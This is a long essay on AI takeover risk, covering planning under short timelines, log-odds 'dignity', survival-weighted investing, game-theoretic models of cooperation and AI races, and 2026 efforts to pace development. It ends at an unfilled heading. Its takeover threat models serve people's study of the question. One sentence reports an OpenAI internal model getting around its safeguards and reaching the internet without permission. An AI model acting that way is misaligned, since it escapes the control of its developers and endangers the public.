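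He still defends slow projects. In March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so it would keep about 80% of its value. In the July interview he conceded that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but this would matter little if the project could do ten times as much good as the alternatives. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI.

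Ord's own examples include Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Such cases show how large the benefits of a slow project can be, but they are successes picked in hindsight. Many new organisations fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and a planner should allow for that too. Ord also accepts that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes work that can start immediately more valuable.

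It would be a serious mistake for everyone in a group to bet on the same takeover date. Members can prepare for different dates, with one person drafting emergency rules while another spends ten years rising through the civil service. If a takeover comes in year three, the civil servant will regret the choice, but Ord points out that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't make it a bad decision.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely a scenario is from how much good someone could do in it. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because very rapid progress could leave a few people in control. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario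 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction if AI arrives in 2027. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Forethought says these estimates are rough, and they rest partly on disputed political judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if authoritarian governments had more influence over it.

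### Dying with dignity

Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely may struggle to keep working towards it. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three solutions: change your psychology, your beliefs or your goals. Yudkowsky chose to change the goal in an April 2022 post known as "Death with Dignity". Survival either happens or it doesn't, so he proposed trying to raise humanity's log odds of survival, which can always go a little higher, and he called such gains dignity.

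Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, but he has said much the same on other days, according to Ladish (2022) in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Yudkowsky wasn't recommending that people stop trying. MIRI's 2024 strategy gave policy and public communication a higher priority than research.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. The base-2 logarithm of these odds gives their value in bits, so doubling the odds adds one bit.

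| Chance of survival before | After gaining one bit | Probability added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Raising a probability from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67% increases its log odds by about one bit, but the second change adds about 167 times as much probability. Someone maximising expected value would value the second change far more, while someone maximising log odds would be indifferent between them.

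If each available project has a known effect on the same starting chance of survival, ranking the projects by probability of survival or by log odds gives the same order. The rankings can differ when a project's effect is uncertain. Suppose a risky plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, while a safe plan guarantees a 0.5% chance. The risky plan gives a higher average chance of survival, 0.55%, but its average log odds are lower, at −8.3 bits compared with −7.6 for the safe plan. Someone whose final goal was to maximize log odds would therefore choose the safe plan, even though it makes survival less likely.

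Yudkowsky agreed in discussion that probability is what counts in the long run, and described dignity as a guide for the short run. Using dignity this way makes sense if many small gains will accumulate. Ten successive gains of one bit, each doubling the odds of survival, would raise the chance from 0.1% to just over 50%. The first adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds nearly 17 points, but the tenth would add very little without the nine before it. If the later gains never come, the first is worth only the tenth of a point it added.

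Stefánsson (2017), in *Gambling with Death*, objects that expected utility gives a particular reduction in risk the same value whatever the original level of risk. Someone forced to play Russian roulette, for instance, might reasonably pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Stefánsson defends an alternative theory that allows such preferences. Even if he is right, log odds are only one of many ways to depart from expected utility, and the problem with the risky plan remains.

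### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds the name depressing, because it suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Outs are the unlikely draws that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. Such a player gains little by limiting the damage, so a good one works out which draws are outs and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish says much of the work in AI safety is finding outs, such as new research approaches or agreements that allow more time and slow the race between companies.

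He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the rest look unlikely. Suppose a plan needs all five of its parts to succeed, and each has an independent 50% chance. The whole plan then has about a 3% chance. Raising one part to 75% raises the total to just under 5%, but raising all five to 75% raises it to about 24%. So one group's effort can look nearly worthless by itself and still be essential to a good joint plan.

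One reader, Joe Collman, warned that card players can often work out their outs, whereas people facing advanced AI cannot. They may mistake something for an out, and they will certainly miss others. Suppose the outs people know about give a 1% chance of survival and the ones they have missed give another 3%. If a reckless plan doubled the known chance and halved the unknown one, its supporters would believe they had doubled the chance of survival, but the total would have fallen from 4% to 3.5%.

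Ladish replied that finding outs is hard whatever slogan people use. He didn't know of any real outs himself and was working on things they would probably require. Another reader compared this to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. On this view, dignity helps because people can often tell which of two plans is more sensible even when both seem to leave no chance of survival.

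Yudkowsky's main worry was that people would assume whatever their favourite plan needed, on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. One reader recalled him saying that a person can make about one such assumption before it becomes a bad idea, but people tend to make several. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is less than 1%. Ladish agrees about the danger, but distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for anyone to survive. The distinction is sound, though people attached to a plan will find it hard to tell the two apart.

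How much an out improves the chance of survival also matters. A drastic measure might be justified if it raised that chance by 2 percentage points, but not if it raised it by 0.02 percentage points. A desperate card player loses nothing by trying the best remaining out, but a government can do serious harm by trying one that barely improves the odds.

Another objection is that the advice works badly when many people follow it. One reader imagined a hundred people, with no shared leadership, each pursuing their own long shot and often working against one another. Collman added that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem. If each of a hundred people independently has a 1% chance of adopting a seriously harmful plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

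Ladish thought that people inclined to rash schemes usually carry them out badly, and that a lack of good plans was the bigger problem. He had recently spoken to a leading researcher who was less motivated after constantly hearing that every plan would fail. Rash schemes and a lack of good plans may both be real problems, and coordination would help with each. A group can encourage members to propose ambitious plans and still require others to check them before anyone acts.

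### Is survival such a long shot?

Karnofsky disputes that survival needs a miracle. He puts the chance of avoiding takeover above 10% even if AI safety research stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries, which he calls "success without dignity". AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, and well-behaved systems would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Companies might also get lucky with simple measures, such as training some AIs to find faults in others. He argues that such measures can work despite their flaws, as a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria.

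If Karnofsky is right, humanity is nearer the middle of the curve, where each bit adds the most probability, so more kinds of work are worthwhile. He thinks ordinary contributions count, including security work, technical standards and good relations with regulators. Someone who expects doom without a miracle will care only about gaining time and supporting exceptionally brilliant people.

Karnofsky was optimistic partly because of how companies trained AI when he wrote. Models learned mostly from human text, with little reinforcement learning (training by reward), though he expected training to become less favourable. Ord describes how reinforcement learning has since become a main route to greater capability. This makes the easiest path to success that Karnofsky imagined less plausible, but it doesn't weaken his broader point that nobody has shown the odds of success to be close to zero.

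### Saving and investing

Individuals face a smaller version of the same choice when deciding what to do with their money. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026), a post on LessWrong, starts from ordinary hedging. A farmer with $550 in costs and 100 bushels of wheat earns $250 if wheat sells for $8 a bushel and loses $150 if it sells for $4. The farmer can reduce this risk with a bet that pays when wheat is cheap. Nobody can hedge against a fatal takeover this way, because the winnings would come too late to be useful.

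The writer therefore plans for the futures in which someone is still around to benefit, an approach called survival weighting. In 2025 the writer and their spouse sold their shares in AI companies, partly because they reasoned that if they were still around to enjoy the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares would probably be worthless. The writer has also planted two avocado trees, which normally take about ten years to bear fruit.

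Survival weighting can reverse the ranking of two investments. Suppose AI shares rise tenfold in the 60% of futures that end in takeover and lose half their value in the other 40%, while a bond gains 50% in both. On average, the shares end up worth 6.2 times their original price and the bond 1.5 times. But in the futures where the owner can still spend the money, the bond is worth three times as much as the shares. This result depends on the assumption that AI shares do badly when people survive, but they might do very well if people survive because AI development goes well.

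The chance of survival affects how much to save, but not the choice between two investments that are useful only to survivors. Suppose someone divides their money between the years before retirement and an equally long retirement, earns no interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of spending. The best share to save is *s*/(1+*s*), where *s* is the chance of reaching a retirement in which money still matters. That share is 50% if *s* is 100%, 29% if *s* is 40%, and 9% if *s* is 10%. A high risk of takeover is therefore a reason to save less, but not to save nothing.

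Bets on takeover itself have the same payment problem. A person who bets on doom can't collect after winning. The sceptic could pay first and get the money back with interest if the world survived, but then the pessimist has to be able to repay. Yudkowsky has to keep money unspent to be a trustworthy partner in his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, and the post calls the bet mainly symbolic. For the same reason, the price in a prediction market on human extinction would be a poor guide to its probability, even though such markets pool knowledge well on other questions.

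Survival weighting alone would be a bad policy for a government because it covers only how to benefit if no takeover happens and leaves out the value of preventing one. The writer treats these as separate goals and has also joined a protest against the AI race. An investor who wants money for preventing a takeover might hold the same shares the writer sold. Forethought notes that stakes in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if powerful AI arrives soon, but in that case their owners probably couldn't spend most of the money effectively in time.

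## Does expecting a takeover make people less able to cooperate beforehand?

Expecting a takeover can make people less able to cooperate, because they value promises about the future less when they doubt that future will come. The effect is clearest when nothing they do changes the danger. If holding back would make a takeover less likely, fear of one gives people a reason to cooperate, though each side still needs some confidence that the other will hold back too.

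### Why a future makes cooperation pay

Two countries fish the same sea. Every year, each can keep to an agreed quota or overfish. Each earns 3 if both keep to the quota and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because overfishing earns a country more whatever the other does, yet both earn more if neither overfishes than if both do.

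If the countries fished only once, neither would have a selfish reason to keep to the quota. Fishing every year gives them one, because a country that cheats this year can lose the other's cooperation in later years. Suppose each country follows a strategy called a grim trigger, keeping to the quota until the other breaks it and then overfishing for good. If *w* is the weight a country gives next year's earnings relative to this year's, keeping to the quota is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1−*w*). Cheating brings in 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1−*w*). Keeping to the quota is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more.

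The weight depends on how patient the country is and on the chance that the game continues. Suppose a country values a guaranteed payment next year at 95% of the same payment now, and a takeover would end both countries' earnings from the sea. If the hazard rate is *h*, the weight is 0.95 × (1−*h*).

| Yearly hazard | Weight on next year | Value of keeping to the quota | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
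| 0% | 0.95 | 60 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 5.71 | 5.90 |

The agreement fails once the hazard passes about 47%, which is about three times the yearly chance of expert-level AI arriving that Kokotajlo's median forecast implies. Other agreements would fail at lower hazards. If a lone cheat earned 10 instead of 5, the weight would have to be at least 0.78, and a 20% hazard would break an agreement that would otherwise hold.

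Cooperation depends on how likely a takeover is in the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. A yearly risk of 50% is only about 1.3% a week. Two firms that trade every week, and can stop as soon as one cheats, still have nearly all of their future trade to protect. A food bank's suppliers might therefore keep delivering under a risk that would make a treaty unworkable if its breaches took a year to discover.

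### When restraint lowers the danger

Two countries developing AI may be causing the hazard, whereas the fishing countries can do nothing about it. In a version of the example with the same earnings, each country chooses between restraining its AI development and racing, and the yearly hazard is 10% if both restrain and 50% if either races.

If both countries restrain themselves, the weight on next year is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so restraint is worth 3/(1−0.855), or about 20.7. A country that races earns 5 this year, but the hazard rises to 50% at once and stays there, because the other country races in return. Racing is worth 5.9, the same as cheating was worth to the fishing countries at a 50% hazard. Restraint is now worth far more than that because it makes a longer future more likely. With these earnings, restraint would be the better choice even if it lowered the hazard only from 50% to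 48%.

The same forecast can therefore weaken one agreement and strengthen another. The fishing countries have a reason to cheat if nobody can change the 50% yearly hazard, while the AI countries have a reason to restrain themselves if the hazard arises only when someone races. Origen's distinction between a prediction and a conditional warning matters in practice because a forecaster who leaves out the condition may make the forecast more likely to come true.

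Both countries may still race. A country that restrains itself while the other races gains nothing this year and doesn't lower the hazard. If it then races too, the whole future is worth 0.9 to it, compared with 1.9 if it had raced from the start. Two countries that each expect the other to race will therefore both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

A little trust would be enough to avoid this. Suppose a country thinks the other will either use the grim trigger or race no matter what. Starting with restraint is worthwhile if the chance of the grim trigger is above about 6%. For the fishing countries, the threshold is about 19% at a fixed 20% hazard, and no amount of trust is enough at a fixed 50% hazard.

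These results depend on the two countries alone controlling the danger. If a third country would keep the hazard at 50% anyway, the other two are in the same position as the fishing countries, with restraint worth 5.71 and racing worth 5.90. The results also depend on a year of racing bringing only a modest prize. If it brought about 20 instead of 5, racing would be worth as much as restraint even though it shortened the future.

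### Cooperation in the laboratory

Experimenters can imitate a hazard by ending a game at random. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas anonymously for money. After each round, a computer continued the game with a probability of either 50% or 75%. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The points for mutual cooperation varied between sessions. Students changed partners after every game and played between 23 and 77 games. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

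| Points for mutual cooperation | 50% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 39% | 85% |

A higher chance of another round raised cooperation at every level of reward. The least favourable combination was a reward of 32 points and a 50% chance of another round. Under those conditions, cooperation could not be an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the early games to under 6% in later ones.

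In the other five combinations, cooperation could be an equilibrium, but the students often failed to reach it. For each one, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked whether the grim trigger would be the better choice against someone equally likely to use it or to defect every time. With practice, cooperation rose from 47% to 71% where it was the better choice and fell from 31% to 22% where it wasn't. So players need a future in which cooperation could benefit them, and cooperating also has to be a reasonable gamble on a partner they don't yet trust.

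The students had to learn all this. In their first game, a better chance of another round made no consistent difference, and at 40 points students cooperated less when another round was more likely (37% against 54%). Governments can't learn from repeated AI takeovers, but they have experience of other agreements. That experience might help, because students whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were more likely to cooperate with the next one, by 34 percentage points in one version of the game.

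The section before last imagined a takeover in exactly five years, which should be worse for cooperation than an uncertain date. In year five, neither country has future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in year four, and the same reasoning carries back to year one. An uncertain date can avoid this because there is always some chance of another year. In 2005, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games whose fixed length matched the random games' average. As theory predicts, players cooperated more when the end was random.

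Even so, people can keep cooperating for a long time when they know the end date. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, told students that each game would last exactly four or exactly eight rounds and had them play 20 or 30 games. In the eight-round version with payoffs more favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. Cooperation broke down after about six rounds in the early games and after four or five in the later ones. The breakdown came earlier as students played more games, as theory predicts, but the shift was very slow. In the four-round version with less favourable payoffs, first-round cooperation declined as students gained experience.

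Embrey and colleagues explain that a longer game encourages cooperation because a player who cooperates until the other defects risks only one bad round, however long the game is, while the possible gains grow with every round. The same reasoning applies to the fishing countries if they know they have exactly five years. Against a cautious cooperator, which cooperates until the other country overfishes, another cautious cooperator earns 15 and a country that always overfishes earns 9. Against a country that always overfishes, a cautious cooperator earns 4 and a country that also always overfishes earns 5. Starting with cooperation is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one in seven chance that the other country is a cautious cooperator. A takeover that was certain to happen would then reduce cooperation mainly in the last year or two.

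These experiments are indirect evidence about a real takeover. They show how people respond to a shrinking future, but the end of a laboratory game costs a student a few dollars and another game starts right away, so they leave out the grief and despair that Scheffler expected.

### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

A group can fail to prevent a disaster that all its members want to avoid. Imagine ten countries that can each give up some AI progress. If they give up 100 units between them, they prevent a takeover. If they give up less, the takeover happens and each country loses 50. If the other nine have given up 10 units each, the tenth will give up 10 to avoid losing 50.

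Now suppose that nobody knows how much is needed, and that every total from 50 to 150 is equally likely. If each of the ten countries gives up 10, there is an even chance that they have done enough. A country that gives up one unit less keeps 1 but raises the risk of takeover by one percentage point, which is an expected loss of 0.5 for itself and 5 for all ten countries together. It therefore cuts back, and so do the others.

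The disaster is just as bad in both versions, so it is the blurred limit that makes cooperation harder. With a sharp limit, each country can see that its own contribution decides the outcome. Agreements on AI face the same problem, because nobody knows at what point a system becomes able to take over. Negotiators could set a limit themselves, such as a score on a dangerous-capability test. Other countries could then respond much more strongly once a system passed that score, even though the true risk wouldn't jump there.

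### Why shared ruin might not deter anyone

In the example of the two AI countries, restraint became more attractive as racing became more dangerous. Tan (2026, first appeared December 2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this needn't happen when two rivals are close to deploying an AI that would give the winner nearly everything. The paper compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy.

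Suppose the AI is worth 30 to the leader if it is safe, deploying it costs 10, and there is an 80% chance that it is safe. If it isn't, each side loses 100, whoever deployed it. The leader expects 80% of 30, minus 20% of 100, minus 10, which is −6. The follower gains nothing if the AI is safe but bears the same expected loss from disaster, so it expects −20. Each side therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by waiting while the other side deploys.

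If the disaster were ten times as bad, the leader would expect −186 and the follower −200. Deploying first would still be better by 14, because both figures include the same expected loss from disaster. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because fewer deployments are worth their risk while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't stop the race, since it wouldn't reduce the winner's prize.

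A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to race. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of going first rises from 14 to 24 when a disaster counts as a loss of 100, and to 114 when it counts as a loss of 1,000. The people most afraid of disaster may then be the keenest to race. A developer that believed its rival was safer would become more willing to wait as the disaster got worse, but few developers seem to believe this.

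The cancellation depends on what the rival does if one side waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys with the same risk, so neither side can avoid the shared danger by waiting. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −20, and an expected loss of 6 would be enough to deter both sides from deploying. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't launch a first strike may well avoid a nuclear war altogether.

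Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would change these incentives and prefers measures that alter the payoffs. If the winner had to give the follower 40% of the prize, the leader in the first example would expect −15.6 and the follower −10.4, so each would rather let the other go first. This works only if both believe that the winner would still share after gaining overwhelming power. Regulators could also require a developer to deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. The ideal deposit is twice each side's loss from disaster. No company or country could pay that if the disaster were human extinction, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

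The models' results differ partly because they cover different periods. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model covers the period before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to join, while Tan's covers the end of the race, when the rival is already accelerating.

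### When two states can both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if the benefits spread. If the winner raced, the model assumes a 15% chance, based on surveys of AI researchers, that people lose control of its AI. If they do, both states suffer a loss *C*.

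The model has four kinds of outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The figures below come from applying their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with moderate uncertainty about who would win.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Evenly matched states, *C* below about 0.8 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other | Evenly matched states, *C* between about 0.8 and 2.2 |
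| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other | Evenly matched states, *C* above about 2.2 |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the other races | A leader that would win nine times in ten at equal speed, *C* below about 2.2 |

If the states are more certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, a small head start is more likely to decide the race, and the thresholds for evenly matched states rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. The thresholds fall if the winner gains a smaller advantage. Under either set of figures, a government that accepted the 15% risk estimate and considered losing control ten times as bad as winning is good would pause even if an equally advanced rival raced.

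That conclusion depends heavily on how the model defines "pause". A pausing state keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and without any risk. With moderate uncertainty, it still has a 32% chance of beating an evenly matched rival that races. Its pause makes everyone safer because it sometimes wins with a safe system.

A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning while its rival continued. It would face the same expected harm from the rival's AI whether it stopped or raced, so *C* would cancel out as in Tan's model. Safe Harmony would disappear, because neither state would stop alone. Two evenly matched states could still both prefer a joint stop if each thought racing alone was too dangerous. But under these assumptions, even an enormous danger would not guarantee a joint stop.

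Roussel and colleagues argue that such agreements are becoming more plausible because concern about AI has grown among researchers, the public and governments since 2023. That is reasonable evidence that people expect more harm from AI than they did, but it doesn't show how governments weigh that harm against defeat by a rival. The model also leaves out domestic politics and any chance to respond once the other side has moved.

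### When companies can respond to each other

Companies can change how fast they develop AI from month to month, and a rival may notice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms, each of which can set its speed anywhere from zero to full at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing together along the threshold.

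Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose that at full speed, a firm's own progress would raise its profits by 40% a year and its rival's would lower them by 36%, while safety advances at half speed. Profits would grow by 4% a year if both firms raced and by 2% if both slowed to match safety, so slowing together would cost each firm 2 percentage points of growth. A leading firm that slowed to the safe pace while its rival caught up would give up half of its own 40%, or 20 points. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, these losses of 2 and 20 points separate three cases.

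| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What firms level with each other and with safety can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 2% to 20% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing down first is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the race continues even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

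Faster safety research makes AI safer and also makes pacing easier. In the example, if safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 1% and 10%, because the firms would give up less by waiting for it. Patience also makes pacing easier when the risk grows with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm cares more about the greater dangers later in a race.

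The leader's choice also depends on how far behind safety already is. If the gap is large, the leader may keep racing even though it would have paced with a smaller gap, because safety would take too long to catch up and existing systems would keep creating risk in the meantime. Firms that delay pacing can therefore lose the chance to do it.

The firms in the model care only about their own profits. They would both race at a 1% annual risk of disaster, although that adds up to a nearly 10% chance over a decade, which the public might find appalling. Even when the firms cooperate, they don't always choose the safest policy, because under some conditions they earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about harm to everyone else, so there is a role for governments that can make them care.

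Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. The ten countries in the earlier example didn't know this, and they failed to cooperate. Real companies are closer to those countries in this respect, so the model probably makes pacing look somewhat easier than it is.

### How much rivals need to see

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. If safety advances at half speed and the delay is a year, a cheating firm can gain a lead of half a year's full-speed progress before anyone responds.

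The delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the risk. With the same growth figures as before, and next year's profits discounted at 5%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about two months at a yearly risk of 2.1%, 20 months at 3%, and ten years at 10%. Above 20%, pacing is possible with any delay. Visibility therefore matters most when the firms see only slightly more reason to pace than to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

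Transparency looks less helpful in other models. According to Roussel and colleagues, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely in an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Developers in that model choose only once, so a developer who learns that the race is close can cut corners but can't offer to slow down if its rival does too. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, so seeing more helps them cooperate.

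Tan expects reliable monitoring to have both effects. Early in a race, it would calm the countries involved if it showed that none of them was close to deployment. Near the end, a lagging country might learn from it that its rival was about to win, and might then rush out an unsafe system. Players in the known-length experiments similarly defected in the last rounds because they had little future cooperation left to protect. Inspections would therefore help most early on, and cooperation near the end would have to rely on something else, such as a credible promise to share the prize.

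## What can a joint human decision change before such an AI exists?

Before a superintelligence exists, people can still decide together when anyone builds it, what values its builders try to give it, and which powers humans keep. By early December 2026, they had made few such decisions. Two companies had delayed some of their work, and the United States and China had agreed to keep talking, but no treaty limited how capable an AI could become.

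According to Premise 3b, joint human decisions made before such an AI exists change neither whether it comes nor what it wants. Amodei, Anthropic's head, rejects this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the odds of a bad outcome aren't fixed, because developers choose how carefully to train a model, how closely to inspect it and whether to hold it back. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but complains that Amodei merely asserts that good choices can make them very small. Premise 3b is false if choices change the risk at all, though it is harder to say whether they can reduce it enough.

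### Who has to agree to a delay

Stopping some developers delays a superintelligence only until the next developer builds one. Suppose three American companies would build it in 24, 25 and 28 months, and the fastest foreign company would need 40. If the leading company stops for a year, that delays it by only one month, because the second company finishes in month 25. A law that stopped all three American companies could delay it by up to 16 months. Any longer delay would require the foreign company to stop as well.

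Nobody knows the real dates, so we can't tell how much a national law could achieve without a treaty. It would achieve less if foreign companies stole or copied American models during the delay. Amodei therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China while American companies slow down.

Slowing down also helps only if people use the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making an AI's aims match the ones people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

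### What people have tried so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, as Roussel and colleagues recount, but the leading companies carried on. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a standing procedure instead. Companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, the company would pause the relevant work and notify its rivals, which would pause similar work. They would resume only once they had adequate safeguards.

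In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported developing it. Roussel and colleagues report a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them commented that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

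In his September essay, Amodei went further and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Some deals between rival companies might be illegal without government help. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

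The table separates what people called for from what they committed themselves to.

| Date | What happened | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Nothing |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI alone, for as long as it chose |
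| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor, with no legal penalty |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue | Both governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Anthropic alone, for at least six weeks |

Only the two company delays directly changed when anyone trained a model. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic moved the first stage of training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic is continuing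 smaller-scale research, which will recover part of the lost time. It also reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety work falls behind.

These are real sacrifices, and they count against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible, but they are brief. In the example above, a six-week delay by the leading company would give the world only one more month.

The governments have committed to less. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' descriptions of their agreement, and neither mentions a limit on development. The descriptions differ mainly in that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the American aims for the November talks in Shenzhen, which included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good methods for testing models. Such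 talks could help the two countries trust each other later, but they don't slow AI development by themselves.

### From promises to law

Amodei welcomed the White House accord but thinks voluntary promises are inadequate, because a single company that breaks them can endanger everyone. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the federal law he proposed on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before selling it, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models. Regulators could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

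He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through only about four such generations of models a year, even if the research between them took no time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Under either rule, the company could still use its older models during the wait, so the process would slow but not stop.

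*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposal's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. President Trump opposes rules that might hold the technology back. In *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, Parks (2026) expects that the question could reach a decisive point in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. Some members want much stricter limits than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

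AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that starting with national rules may be better than waiting for an international agreement. According to the paper, the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. If that is right, a first delay mainly requires a decision to impose one.

### The case for a treaty

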